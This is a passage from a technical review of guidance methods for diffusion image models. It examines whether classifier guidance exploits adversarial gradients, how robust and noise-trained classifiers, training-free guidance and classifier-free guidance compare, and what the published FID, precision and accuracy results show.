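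Some of that gap may come from differences between the two diffusion models and from the finite number of steps. The unconditional model can also be compared with itself, with and without guidance. With a perfect classifier, requesting images evenly across all the classes would roughly reproduce the model's unguided output, and FID should have stayed near 26. It got worse by almost 7 points, so the classifier's gradients were probably already wrong at the weakest setting in the table.

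Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found the same kind of mismatch in one-dimensional data with two narrow clusters, one per class, at −1 and +1. A conditional diffusion model moved samples to the correct cluster along nearly straight paths. An unconditional model guided by a classifier bent the paths away from the classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure of the class. Zhao and Schwing attribute the mismatch to the original derivation's assumption that noise is added in the same way whatever the label. That assumption seems safe because the noising process never uses the label, and errors in the trained networks are a likelier cause.

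Their account of why large scales help is more convincing. Weak guidance leaves samples near the decision boundary, where features of several classes mix, and stronger guidance moves them away from it. This would explain why the classifier assigned 50% probability to images with no recognizable subject, and why a larger scale produced corgis instead. The explanation doesn't require adversarial gradients, but it does require a decent classifier. When Zhao and Schwing used a linear classifier instead and kept the diffusion model and starting noise fixed, many samples at scale 1 ended in the wrong cluster.

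Chidambaram and colleagues saw a similar push in the ImageNet model itself. They took the direction from the average image of the other classes to the average image of the requested class, and found that samples moved further along it as guidance got stronger. This is a rough check, because each average used only 50 images and they call the direction very noisy.

### Were the metrics under attack?

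Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that they could raise the gradient scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". In the main text, they support this with sample images and the metrics in the table. Those metrics all depend on an image classifier's features.

Ho and Salimans had that dependence in mind when they asked whether classifier guidance amounts to an adversarial attack. A standard attack changes an image in small steps along a classifier's gradient until the classifier's output changes. Classifier guidance also follows a classifier's gradient in small steps. They responded by building an alternative with no classifier, which achieved a similar trade-off between FID and Inception Score. This shows that the gains are possible without an attack, but they did not test classifier guidance itself, so whether it acts as an attack remains open.

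The suspicion that guidance raises Inception Score through adversarial patterns is weakened by the fact that the guiding classifier and Inception-V3, which computes the score, are different networks. A pattern that fools the guiding classifier raises the score only if it also fools Inception-V3. It must also survive sampling. Each step adds fresh noise, and the diffusion model then removes whatever looks unlike a natural image, which probably includes most of the faint patterns that adversarial attacks rely on.

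Guidance can be used to produce adversarial images deliberately. *NatADiff* (2025) aims the gradient at a wrong class. Stronger guidance fools the classifier more often, but too much pushes samples away from natural images. Ordinary guidance differs because the generator can raise the classifier's score by drawing the requested class.

### Why low classification loss leaves the gradient free

A classifier that is nearly always right may still be a poor guide. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, which depends on the classifier's probabilities at the training images. Guidance uses the slopes of those probabilities with respect to the image, and two functions can have nearly the same values everywhere but very different slopes.

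The usual citation for this point is Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They begin with the logits, the raw class scores $f_i(x)$ that a classifier turns into probabilities:

$$p(y=i\mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding any function $g(x)$ to every logit of a classifier changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$. The probabilities, loss and accuracy stay the same, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) reproduce this proof in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* and conclude that the gradients used in guidance are equally unconstrained.

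The proof does not apply to guidance, because guidance follows the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$, which is the loss gradient with its sign reversed, and Srinivas and Fleuret say explicitly that the shift leaves loss gradients unchanged. An argument in their appendix does apply. Adding a small, fast ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but changes its slope by up to $\epsilon m$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the gradient at a pixel could be off by 10, though no accuracy test would detect the ripple.

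In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) formalized this observation for diffusion. They proved that, for almost any data in which the classes overlap, there are classifiers whose predictions converge to the true probabilities but whose guidance gradients do not converge to the true gradients. In a 50-dimensional simulation, they added ripples to the true probabilities and raised the ripples' frequency while shrinking their amplitude. In one version, the KL divergence from the true probabilities fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, while the mean squared error of the gradient rose from about 4 to 300.

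Sahu and colleagues also proved that if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities, a KL divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ between its predictions and those probabilities limits the mean squared gradient error to roughly $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ can't be improved, so reducing the KL divergence a hundredfold lowers this limit only tenfold. They caution that typical deep networks may not meet all of the proof's smoothness conditions.

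If such a ripple changes the log-probability by at most 0.001, then at scale 10 it changes the weight of any image in the tilted target by about 1% at most. The target barely changes, so any serious harm to the images would have to come from the sampler, whose finite steps can turn a steep local slope into a large jump. Some of these jumps should cancel, because the slope of a fast ripple keeps changing sign between steps.

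A ripple this small also can't raise the classifier's probability from 1% to 99% on an image with no recognizable object. A change that large requires the classifier's values, as well as its slopes, to be badly wrong somewhere. The argument that training leaves the gradients free and the suspicion that they act adversarially therefore concern different errors, although Kawar and colleagues present them together. Cross-entropy training allows both errors because it barely constrains the classifier on images far from the training data.

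Sahu and colleagues tested whether smoothness also matters for trained networks, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained two noise-aware classifiers with the same layers but different activation functions, the nonlinear functions between layers. One classifier used smooth functions and the other used functions with kinks. Accuracy was 86.7% for the smooth classifier and 86.1% for the kinked one, and their losses differed by 0.0005, but the kinked classifier had much larger gradients. When each guided a diffusion model, a separate classifier trained on clean digits recognised the requested digit more often in the images guided by the smooth one. Classifiers with similar test results can therefore differ as guides, at least on small grey digits.

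### A guide trained to resist attacks

Kawar and colleagues tested the suspicion that a standard classifier's gradients are partly adversarial by guiding ImageNet generation with a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. If the suspicion was right, this robust classifier should guide better. Earlier researchers had found that the gradients of robust classifiers highlight features a person would associate with the class. Training on Gaussian noise has a similar but weaker effect, which may partly explain why Dhariwal and Nichol's noisy-image classifier worked as well as it did.

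Kawar and colleagues kept the same architecture and changed the training data. For each photograph, they picked a random timestep and added the matching noise. They then attacked the noisy image, taking up to seven small steps along the gradient that most increased the classifier's loss and keeping the total change within a Euclidean length of 0.5. They stopped the attack as soon as the classifier got the label wrong, because a full attack on top of heavy noise would have overwhelmed the classifier early in training. They trained the classifier to give the attacked image its true label. The permitted change is tiny compared with even light Gaussian noise, which has a length of about 22 at 128-by-128 resolution when its standard deviation is 0.1.

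They first compared the two classifiers with little help from a generator, changing photographs directly to maximise the probability of another class. The robust classifier produced recognisable features of the new class, while the standard one left more adversarial noise. So Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier had adversarial directions. The comparison under guidance shows how much these directions mattered when a diffusion model mostly determined the image.

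In guiding a conditional model on ImageNet at 128-by-128, the robust classifier lowered FID to 2.85, from 2.97 with the standard classifier. Precision rose from 0.78 to 0.82 and recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. FID without guidance was 5.91, so the standard classifier lowered it by 2.94 points and robust training lowered it by another 0.12, about 4% more. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the best FID was 7.62 with the standard classifier and 7.58 with the robust one.

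Kawar and colleagues also collected human judgments, which matter more here because FID may itself be unreliable. They showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair sharing a class and random seed, and asked which image was more realistic and better matched the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust guide, 32.4% favoured the standard one, and the rest saw no difference. The robust guide therefore received about 55% of the answers that expressed a preference. The robust image won 61.5% of the pairs and the standard image won 31.5%.

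The two guides were not at the same scale, however. Each ran at the setting with its best FID, which was 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the standard one. A larger scale usually raises precision and lowers recall, and that is the pattern in the headline numbers. It could also sway people who are judging how well an image matches its label. Their sweep over scales allows a fairer comparison:

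| Scale | Standard guide: precision, recall | Robust guide: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.74, 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.53 | 0.82, 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.46 | 0.86, 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86, 0.37 | 0.89, 0.39 |

From scale 1 upwards, the robust guide has slightly better precision and recall than the standard guide, so the improvement isn't just the effect of stronger guidance. The advantage in precision grows from zero at scale 0.5 to 0.03 at scale 4. The gap should have grown much wider if the standard guide's adversarial directions came to dominate as guidance got stronger.

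The result is also evidence on whether classifier guidance inflates FID. If much of the standard guide's 2.94-point gain had come from attacking the metric's classifier, a guide with fewer adversarial gradients should have lost some of that gain. Instead, FID improved slightly, and human preference also improved. Most likely, exploitation occurred but did little harm at the guidance scales people used.

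This is not a strict upper limit, because the robust classifier resists only small perturbations and may have larger errors of its own that both guides would share. Robust training can also make a classifier less accurate, which would hide part of the benefit. Survey participants saw no images made at scale 10, where Dhariwal and Nichol claimed there were no adversarial examples.

### Scoring the images with a classifier that did not guide them

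A more direct test keeps the standard guide and scores its samples with a held-out classifier as well. In *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling*, Dinh, Liu and Xu (2024) trained a second classifier with the same architecture and performance as Dhariwal and Nichol's but different weights. They guided ImageNet samples with the original and scored them with both. The original classified 90.8% of the samples as the requested class, the second classifier only 62.5%, and ResNet-152, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs, 34.2%.

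At least 28 of every 100 images therefore satisfied the guide but not its twin. Dinh and colleagues call this model-fitting, by analogy with overfitting. The sampler adjusts pixels to suit one classifier, much as training can adjust weights to suit one dataset. In their goldfish samples, guidance at every step often produced the colour orange at the expense of the fish's other features.

This is the strongest evidence of exploitation against a noise-trained guide. It is hard to attribute the result to a weak held-out scorer, since the twin was as good a classifier as the guide. The ResNet figure is harder to interpret, because a clean-image classifier may misclassify generated images for reasons unrelated to guidance. The twin's 62.5% is still far above the 0.1% expected by chance, so most of the images did contain something both networks recognised as the class.

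The timing suggests that the damage comes from the later sampling steps. The guide's loss fell almost to zero within roughly the first 120 steps, while the twin's loss stayed high until near the end. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that when a classifier is very confident, its loss gradient is close to zero, so small random errors left over from training can dominate it. If this happened here, much of the later guidance may have been amplified noise. Dinh and colleagues got better images by guiding only 35 steps rather than all of them, which fits this explanation, although skipping steps may also reduce the total amount of guidance.

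The 28-point gap between twins measures how far the guide's score overstates success, while the 4% gain from a robust guide measures how much the pictures improve when the guide is harder to fool. These results are compatible because a sampler can greatly inflate its guide's score and still improve the picture, provided the diffusion model keeps the picture close to natural images and most of the guide's push is in a useful direction.

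The same gap counts against the original suspicion about the metrics. If patterns fitted to one classifier carry over so poorly to another with the same architecture, they are unlikely to explain why the guided images scored much higher with Inception-V3, a quite different network.

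## Image classifiers trained on clean images as guides

A guide trained on noisy images needs its own training run, and another for each new condition or noise schedule. Training-free guidance avoids this by applying a network already trained on clean images, such as an ordinary photograph classifier or CLIP, to the diffusion model's estimate of the finished image. Preference reward models can guide text-to-image sampling in the same way.

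Classifiers trained on clean images don't work as guides when they are given the noisy image directly. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* tested one trained on clean 64-by-64 photographs to tell whether a face is female. Its accuracy fell to random guessing within the first 100 steps of a 400-step noising process. When used as a guide, it distorted the samples so much that the diffusion model could not correct them, and the run produced no images.

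### Scoring an estimate of the finished image

The estimate comes from Tweedie's formula. Many combinations of clean image and noise could have produced the same noisy image $x_t$. Averaging the noising equation over those combinations gives

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t] + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_t]$$

A network that minimises squared error learns to output the average noise, so its prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ can replace $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_t]$. Solving for the average clean image gives

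$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} \approx \mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]$$

At each step, the sampler computes $\hat{x}_0$, passes it to the scorer $f$ and measures the loss $\ell(f(\hat{x}_0),y)$ against the requested condition $y$. It then backpropagates through the scorer and the diffusion model to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_t$, and shifts the next image in the direction that lowers the loss.

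Backpropagating through the diffusion model takes a lot of memory but also changes the gradient in a useful way. *TFG* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a unified version and benchmark of these methods, shows that with a perfect diffusion model, this backpropagation multiplies the scorer's gradient by the covariance of the clean images that $x_t$ might become. If those images hardly vary along some faint adversarial pattern, the multiplication should nearly remove that pattern from the gradient.

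This filtering evidently isn't enough. On CIFAR-10, DPS, which backpropagates through the diffusion model, reached 50.1% accuracy with an FID of 172. MPGD, which skips that backpropagation, reached 38.0% with an FID of 88.3. The benchmark's tuning favoured accuracy, so DPS may simply have used stronger guidance.

### An average inside the loss

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, compare the exact guidance term with the one that training-free methods use:

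$$\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell(f(x_0),y)}\mid x_t\big] \quad\longrightarrow\quad -\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]),y\big)$$

The exact term scores each possible finished image and then averages the results. The replacement averages the images first and scores the average.

Suppose the data contain only the values −1 and +1, and the loss is $x_0^2$. Both values have a loss of 1, so the exact gradient is zero and guidance should not change the sample. The training-free loss is the square of the average $x_0$, which is lowest when the average is 0. Guidance therefore holds the sample near 0, a value that never occurs in the data. This is sampler error, because a perfect scorer wouldn't prevent it. A perfect noise-trained classifier would avoid it at scale 1, because it outputs the average probability directly.

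The LGD-MC method tries to restore the missing average by scoring several random images drawn from a Gaussian centred on $\hat{x}_0$. Shen and colleagues argue that this works in one dimension but not for images. In high dimensions nearly all the draws lie on a thin shell around the centre, and the real candidates for the finished image probably lie elsewhere, since adding random noise to every pixel of a photograph does not produce an alternative photograph. In a test by Ye and colleagues, accuracy stayed at about 65% and FID at about 91 when the number of draws rose from one to four. They conclude that the added noise helps the sampler, but that the precision of the average hardly matters.

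The error from averaging shrinks during sampling because fewer clean images remain compatible with $x_t$. By the last step, $\hat{x}_0$ is practically the finished image, so if the scorer gives a bad image a low loss at that point, the error comes from the scorer rather than from averaging.

### Why early estimates mislead the scorer

Early in sampling, $\hat{x}_0$ is blurry and doesn't look like a photograph. Ye and colleagues note that the scorer has rarely been trained on similar images, which makes its gradient unstable and noisy. *ExpertGen* (2025), a paper on generating faces, describes the resulting guidance as unreliable at most time steps. Reward models trained on complete answers have a similar problem with partially written text.

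Errors in the predicted noise make the early estimates worse because Tweedie's formula divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, an error becomes about ten times larger in $\hat{x}_0$. A diffusion model that predicts the clean image directly does not amplify errors this way. A perfect network of either kind would still produce the same blurry $\hat{x}_0$.

In *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared networks trained to predict the noise with networks trained to predict the clean data, using points along two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space. The networks had the same architecture, and a classifier guided them at the same strength. With clean-data prediction, 93.3% of samples stayed close to the lines, compared with 0.5% with noise prediction.

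Since the guide was the same, its errors can't explain the gap. Guidance may not explain the whole gap either, because noise prediction can fail in high dimensions even without guidance. Lee and Lee cite an earlier comparison of identically trained image models that work directly on pixels, in which FID was 372 with noise prediction and 8.62 with clean-image prediction.

### A low loss and no indigo bird

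Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs, to guide an ImageNet diffusion model toward an image of an indigo bird. They recorded the classifier's loss at every step and compared it with the loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. The loss oscillated at first, then fell quickly to about the level of the real photographs, both in a run where the guidance succeeded and in one where the picture contained no indigo bird.

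Averaging over possible images can't explain this failure, because little uncertainty remains at the end of sampling. The classifier assigned a low loss to an image without the requested object, as one would expect from reward hacking. In the final version of the paper, Shen and colleagues call gradients "misaligned" when they lower the loss without moving the image towards the request. They chose this run as an illustration and give no failure rate.

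They also prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, guidance lowers the loss steadily once the sampling steps make only small changes to the image. A falling loss therefore shows that the optimisation is working, but not whether the guidance has succeeded.

To see what the gradients contain, Shen and colleagues removed the diffusion model. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards the class "cock" or "goldfinch". The accumulated gradient resembled the requested bird when it came from a noise-trained classifier, but had no recognisable features when it came from the ResNet-50 trained on clean images.

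This agrees with the evidence that training on noisy images makes gradients less adversarial, but the two classifiers differed in more than their training images. Unlike ResNet-50, the noise-trained classifier also received a timestep that counted down from 1,000, so it could work from coarse shapes to fine detail.

### How noise smooths a loss

Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to smoothness. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving its input a distance $d$ changes its output by at most $Ld$. A small constant limits how much a tiny adversarial change can do. Their result starts with a loss of size at most $C$, however jagged, and averages it over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$:

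$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)]$$

The averaged loss is Lipschitz with constant $C\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. To see why, note that moving $x$ only shifts the Gaussian weights used in the average. The derivative therefore acts on the smooth Gaussian and never on the jagged loss. Along a unit direction $u$, the slope is

$$u^\top\nabla\hat\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,u^\top\epsilon\big] \le \frac{C}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,|u^\top\epsilon| = \frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

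The last step holds because $u^\top\epsilon$ is a standard normal variable, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8.

Suppose $C = 10$ and an adversary may change the image by a Euclidean length of 0.5, the limit Kawar and colleagues used to train their robust classifier. At $\sigma = 1$, the averaged loss can change by at most 4. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is 40, which gives no guarantee because the loss can never change by that much. Noise therefore protects a guide early in sampling and much less near the end. This fits the evidence from Dinh and colleagues that a noise-trained guide does most of its damage in later steps.

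The theorem applies only loosely to real classifiers. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so $C$ exists only if something caps the loss. A noise-trained classifier is also a separate network that learns from noisy examples, so it only approximates the average above. Sahu and colleagues' ripples show that such a network can predict well and still have the wrong slopes.

The guide's smoothness also affects the sampler. Shen and colleagues bound the error from using a finite number of steps, and the bound grows with the guide's Lipschitz constant. A less smooth guide may therefore need more steps even if its gradients point the right way on average.

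### Random augmentations and adaptive steps

A sampler could smooth a clean-image classifier by scoring many noisy copies of $\hat{x}_0$, but Shen and colleagues say that images would need impractically many. They instead apply a set $\mathcal{T}$ of ten random transformations, including shifts, resizing, colour changes and blanked-out patches, and average the gradients:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(T(\hat{x}_0)),y\big)$$

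Shifting an image of a bird by a few pixels leaves the bird recognisable but can disrupt an adversarial pattern, which often depends on exact pixel positions. Averaging gradients over transformed copies of the image should therefore preserve the useful part of the gradient and cancel much of the rest. In a repeat of the 1,000-step test with this augmentation, ResNet-50's gradients showed the colour and shape of the requested bird. The ten transformations increased the time per sampling step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds.

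The second change adapts the size of each guidance step. The sampler multiplies the gradient by $\|\epsilon_\theta\|/\|g_t\|^2$, so a gradient half as long produces a move twice as long. This helps when the unguided image is far from the request. With 50 sampling steps, an existing method called FreeDoM couldn't make faces look left when the unguided faces mostly looked right, but it could with adaptive step sizes.

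The rule may also take large steps when the scorer's loss is already near its minimum and its small gradient is mostly error. The textbook version, the Polyak step size, shrinks as the loss nears its minimum, but this rule uses the size of the predicted noise instead.

Shen and colleagues added both changes to FreeDoM and generated faces from 1,000 examples of each type of condition. Distance measures the mismatch with the condition, and lower is better in every column:

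| Condition | FreeDoM: distance | FreeDoM: FID | Both changes: distance | Both changes: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 38.65 | 1575.7 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 52.18 | 30.41 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 46.13 | 10.72 | 41.25 |

The distances are weak evidence because Shen and colleagues followed FreeDoM's evaluation, which Lee and Lee criticise for measuring success with the same networks used for guidance. FID, which is more independent of the guide, fell by 11–21%.

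However, the baseline figures vary a lot between papers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Training-Free Guided Diffusion by ADMM*, report FIDs of 53.08, 70.97 and 55.91 for FreeDoM on the same three types of condition. These are 10 to 19 points higher than Shen and colleagues' figures for FreeDoM, while the two changes lowered FID by 5 to 11 points. Comparisons within one paper are therefore safer than comparisons between papers. Zhang and colleagues' method keeps two versions of the image, one updated by the diffusion model and one by the guide, and gradually brings them together. It had an FID of 30.18 with segmentation maps.

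The main image experiments used augmentation and adaptive steps together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from reducing adversarial gradients. A test on human motion suggests that adaptive steps account for some of it. In that test, Shen and colleagues used a formula as the guide, which penalised missing a target or hitting an obstacle. They left out augmentation because no neural network computed the guidance. For walking, the target error fell from 1.64 to 0.43 and the obstacle penalty from 7.55 to 0.31. A formula has no learned errors to exploit, so this gain came from better optimisation.

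Shen and colleagues concede that adversarial gradients "cannot be fully eliminated without training". *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), for example, still uses adversarial training of the guide to counter these gradients.

### Checking one CLIP network with another

For text prompts on ImageNet, Shen and colleagues guided image generation with CLIP-B/16 and evaluated the results with CLIP-L/14, a larger CLIP network, so that adversarial images fitted to the guide would be less likely to score well. Their method scored 27.7 on the evaluating network, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM. They also saw poorly shaped objects in some of FreeDoM's images and suspected that adversarial gradients were the cause.

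How useful the second network is as a check depends on the type of error. Dinh and colleagues' twin classifiers often disagreed about guided images despite sharing an architecture. Patterns fitted to the pixel-level quirks of CLIP-B/16 probably also transfer poorly to CLIP-L/14, so the higher score is reasonable evidence that the method didn't merely exploit those quirks.

The two CLIP networks are more likely to share errors of understanding, because they had the same training objective and the same collection of captioned images. Shen and colleagues found that no method could follow prompts such as "left to" or "below", and they attribute this to CLIP. CLIP-L/14 would probably miss the same mistake when grading the pictures.

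Even separately trained classifiers can share errors, because they learn the same shortcuts. *NatADiff* describes a classifier that relies on the ocean to recognise sharks and so misses one lying on sand. Shortcuts like this often cause several classifiers to misclassify the same natural photograph. A human rating or a scorer trained on a different task would be a stronger check than another CLIP network.

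### Steadying the gradient over time

Augmentation averages the gradient over altered copies of one estimate. The 2025 work on non-robust classifiers averages it over successive sampling steps instead. Applying the clean-image face classifier to $\hat{x}_0$ restored high accuracy on noisy inputs, but its gradients still changed more between neighbouring steps than those of a noise-trained classifier. The proposed remedy is an exponential moving average:

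$$\nu_t = 0.99\,\nu_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

Here $\nu_{t-1}$ is the average from the previous sampling step and $g_t$ is the new gradient. Gradient components that keep changing direction mostly cancel, while consistent ones build up. The average starts at zero and the method omits the usual correction, so guidance is weak during the early steps, when $\hat{x}_0$ is least reliable. An adversarial direction that stayed the same from step to step would survive the averaging.

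The evaluation used 50,176 generated faces and measured class FID, which compares them only with real faces of the requested class. The stabilised clean-image classifier had a class FID of 13.9, the best of all the guides, including the noise-trained classifier. On a synthetic set of sports balls, guidance towards baseballs lowered class FID from 155.2 to 18.5.

Class FID fell and then rose as guidance got stronger. With the noise-trained classifier, it began rising at a scale of about 40. The accuracy figures can't show whether this rise reflects exploitation, because the guiding classifier was also used to measure accuracy. On larger faces, the guiding classifier labeled over 99% of the results as female, although some male faces had changed only slightly.

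Another common technique, called recurrence or time travel, adds noise back to the image after a guided step and repeats the step. The new noise probably erases faint patterns but leaves large shapes intact. Ye and colleagues tested the technique on CIFAR-10, using a separate classifier to measure accuracy. Four passes instead of one raised their method's accuracy from 52.0% to 77.1% and lowered FID from 91.7 to 73.9. A guide trained on noisy images reached 85% accuracy.

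*Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) corrects Ye and colleagues' training-free method to keep samples closer to the region of natural images. In one label-guidance test, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 84.4% while FID fell from 77.5 to 47.1. This suggests that drift away from natural images was hurting the guidance as well as the pictures. If training-free guides had gained their accuracy mainly through that drift, the correction should have lowered accuracy.

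### Accuracy and realism under stronger guidance

On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found that weak training-free guidance often produced images unrelated to the label, while strong guidance produced many that looked highly unnatural. *NatADiff* used the same guidance term to generate adversarial images, which fooled the classifier more often as guidance got stronger.

Classifiers trained on clean images can still be useful guides. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2023) adapted off-the-shelf classifiers for guidance using calibration, the match between a classifier's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. They report improvements of up to 20% on strong ImageNet diffusion models.

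Lee and Lee give the most detailed evidence on strength. They guided ImageNet models towards 143 bird species with one public bird classifier and measured accuracy with another. At each strength they generated 9,152 images and compared them with real photographs of the target species, using a class FID. Accuracy on the second classifier generally rose with strength, but realism depended on the diffusion model:

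- **PixelFlow**, which predicts the difference between the clean image and the noise, improved from a class FID of 44.1 without guidance to 36.2 at strength 2. Under strong guidance it worsened to 47.7.
- **DiT**, which predicts noise, gained accuracy between strengths 0.1 and 0.5, from about 26.6% to 29.6%. Class FID hardly changed, from 38.1 to 36.7, and many of the images had similar poses and dark backgrounds.
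- **JiT-H**, which predicts the clean image, kept improving up to strength 8, where its class FID was 30.6.

PixelFlow's curve resembles overoptimization, except that even the held-out accuracy kept rising while the images became less realistic. Lee and Lee warn that two classifiers with similar biases can miss the same artefacts. Another possible explanation is that the images showed the right species but looked worse in other ways.

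The guiding classifier was the same for all three models, so its errors alone can't explain why only PixelFlow got worse. The accuracy of $\hat{x}_0$ probably affects whether guidance exploits those errors. The models also differ in architecture and size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of what they predict.

A style-transfer test shows a different problem, where the score leaves out part of what the user wants. Lee and Lee guided images towards the style of a painting with one CLIP network and measured style with another. At guidance strength 10, DiT's images matched the style closely, but a separate classifier recognised the original subject in only 1.5% of them, down from 89% without style guidance. For JiT-H, the figure was about 80% at the same strength. The style score measured texture statistics, so losing the subject did not lower it.

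Most published evaluations would miss such damage. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods, and 15 reported neither precision nor recall. They considered these the only measures in the survey able to detect departures from natural images. None of the papers both varied guidance strength systematically and used a measure designed to separate successful guidance from loss of quality.

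## Classifier-free guidance and damage without a reward model

Strong guidance from a classifier reduces variety and can make images look unnatural. An experimenter needs to check whether strong guidance does the same without a classifier before blaming the classifier's errors. Classifier-free guidance is the natural control because it steers a diffusion model using only the model's own predictions. Ho and Salimans developed it because they suspected that classifier guidance was an adversarial attack. Almost all text-to-image systems now use it.

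### Extrapolating from two predictions

Ho and Salimans trained one network to predict noise both with and without a class label, by replacing the label with a blank token in a random share of the training examples. At each sampling step, the sampler runs the network twice on the same noisy image $x$, once with the label $c$ and once with the blank, and combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x,c) - w\,\epsilon(x)$$

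At $w = 0$ this is ordinary sampling for class $c$. Suppose the network predicts a noise value of 0.5 at one pixel with the label and 0.3 without it. At $w = 4$ the sampler uses $5 \times 0.5 - 4 \times 0.3 = 1.3$, far above both predictions. Most later papers report the total weight on the conditional prediction, written here as $\gamma = 1 + w$, so $\gamma = 1$ means no guidance.

The formula comes from a classifier hidden in the two predictions. By Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, so an image probably belongs to a class if the label makes the image much more probable. With exact noise predictions $\epsilon^*$, the gradient of this implicit classifier is

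$$\nabla_x \log p(c\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x) = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\big[\epsilon^*(x,c)-\epsilon^*(x)\big]$$

Adding $w$ times this gradient to the conditional score gives the update above. So with perfect networks, classifier-free guidance would be identical to guidance by a perfect noise-aware classifier.

Trained networks break this identity. A classifier's log-probability assigns one number to each image, like a height on a map, so its changes around any closed loop must sum to zero. A network that outputs a separate number for every pixel need not satisfy this constraint. In two dimensions, for instance, the arrows $(-x_2, x_1)$ circle the origin. If they were the slopes of a map, following them around a loop would lead uphill all the way back to the starting point, which is impossible. The difference between two learned noise predictions can contain this kind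 of rotation, so in general it is not the gradient of any classifier's log-probability. Ho and Salimans conclude that the method can't be a gradient-based attack on a classifier.

That argument is probably weaker in practice than in theory. If the networks are accurate, the rotation is small and the update still mostly increases the implicit classifier's log-probability. For a control experiment, it matters more that nobody trained a separate network to score the images and that no image classifier's gradient enters the sampler.

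### Metrics and colours under stronger guidance

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 ImageNet images at each of many guidance strengths. For the 64-by-64 results below, they trained the network with the blank label 10% of the time. The 128-by-128 results use 256 sampling steps.

| $w$ | FID, 64×64 | Inception Score, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 | Inception Score, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
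| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3 | 24.83 | 250.4 | 19.77 | 407.4 |
| 4 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

At 64-by-64 resolution, FID improved slightly at $w = 0.1$ but was about 15 times worse by $w = 4$, while Inception Score rose nearly fivefold. The sampler had no scorer to exploit, yet these results look like overoptimization if Inception Score is treated as the proxy reward and FID as the true reward. Individual images became clearer and the set became less varied, a change that raises Inception Score but worsens FID. The same pair of curves under classifier guidance therefore can't show that the sampler exploited the classifier.

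The 128-by-128 images generated with strong guidance ($w = 3$) also had saturated colours. An experimenter who added a preference reward could easily blame the saturation on that reward.

At its best guidance strength, classifier-free guidance reached an FID of 2.43 on 128-by-128 images, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance with about as many steps. But classifier-free guidance runs the diffusion network twice per step, and with half as many steps its FID was 3.02, so the two methods perform about equally well for the same amount of computation.

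### Why the sampler misses its nominal target

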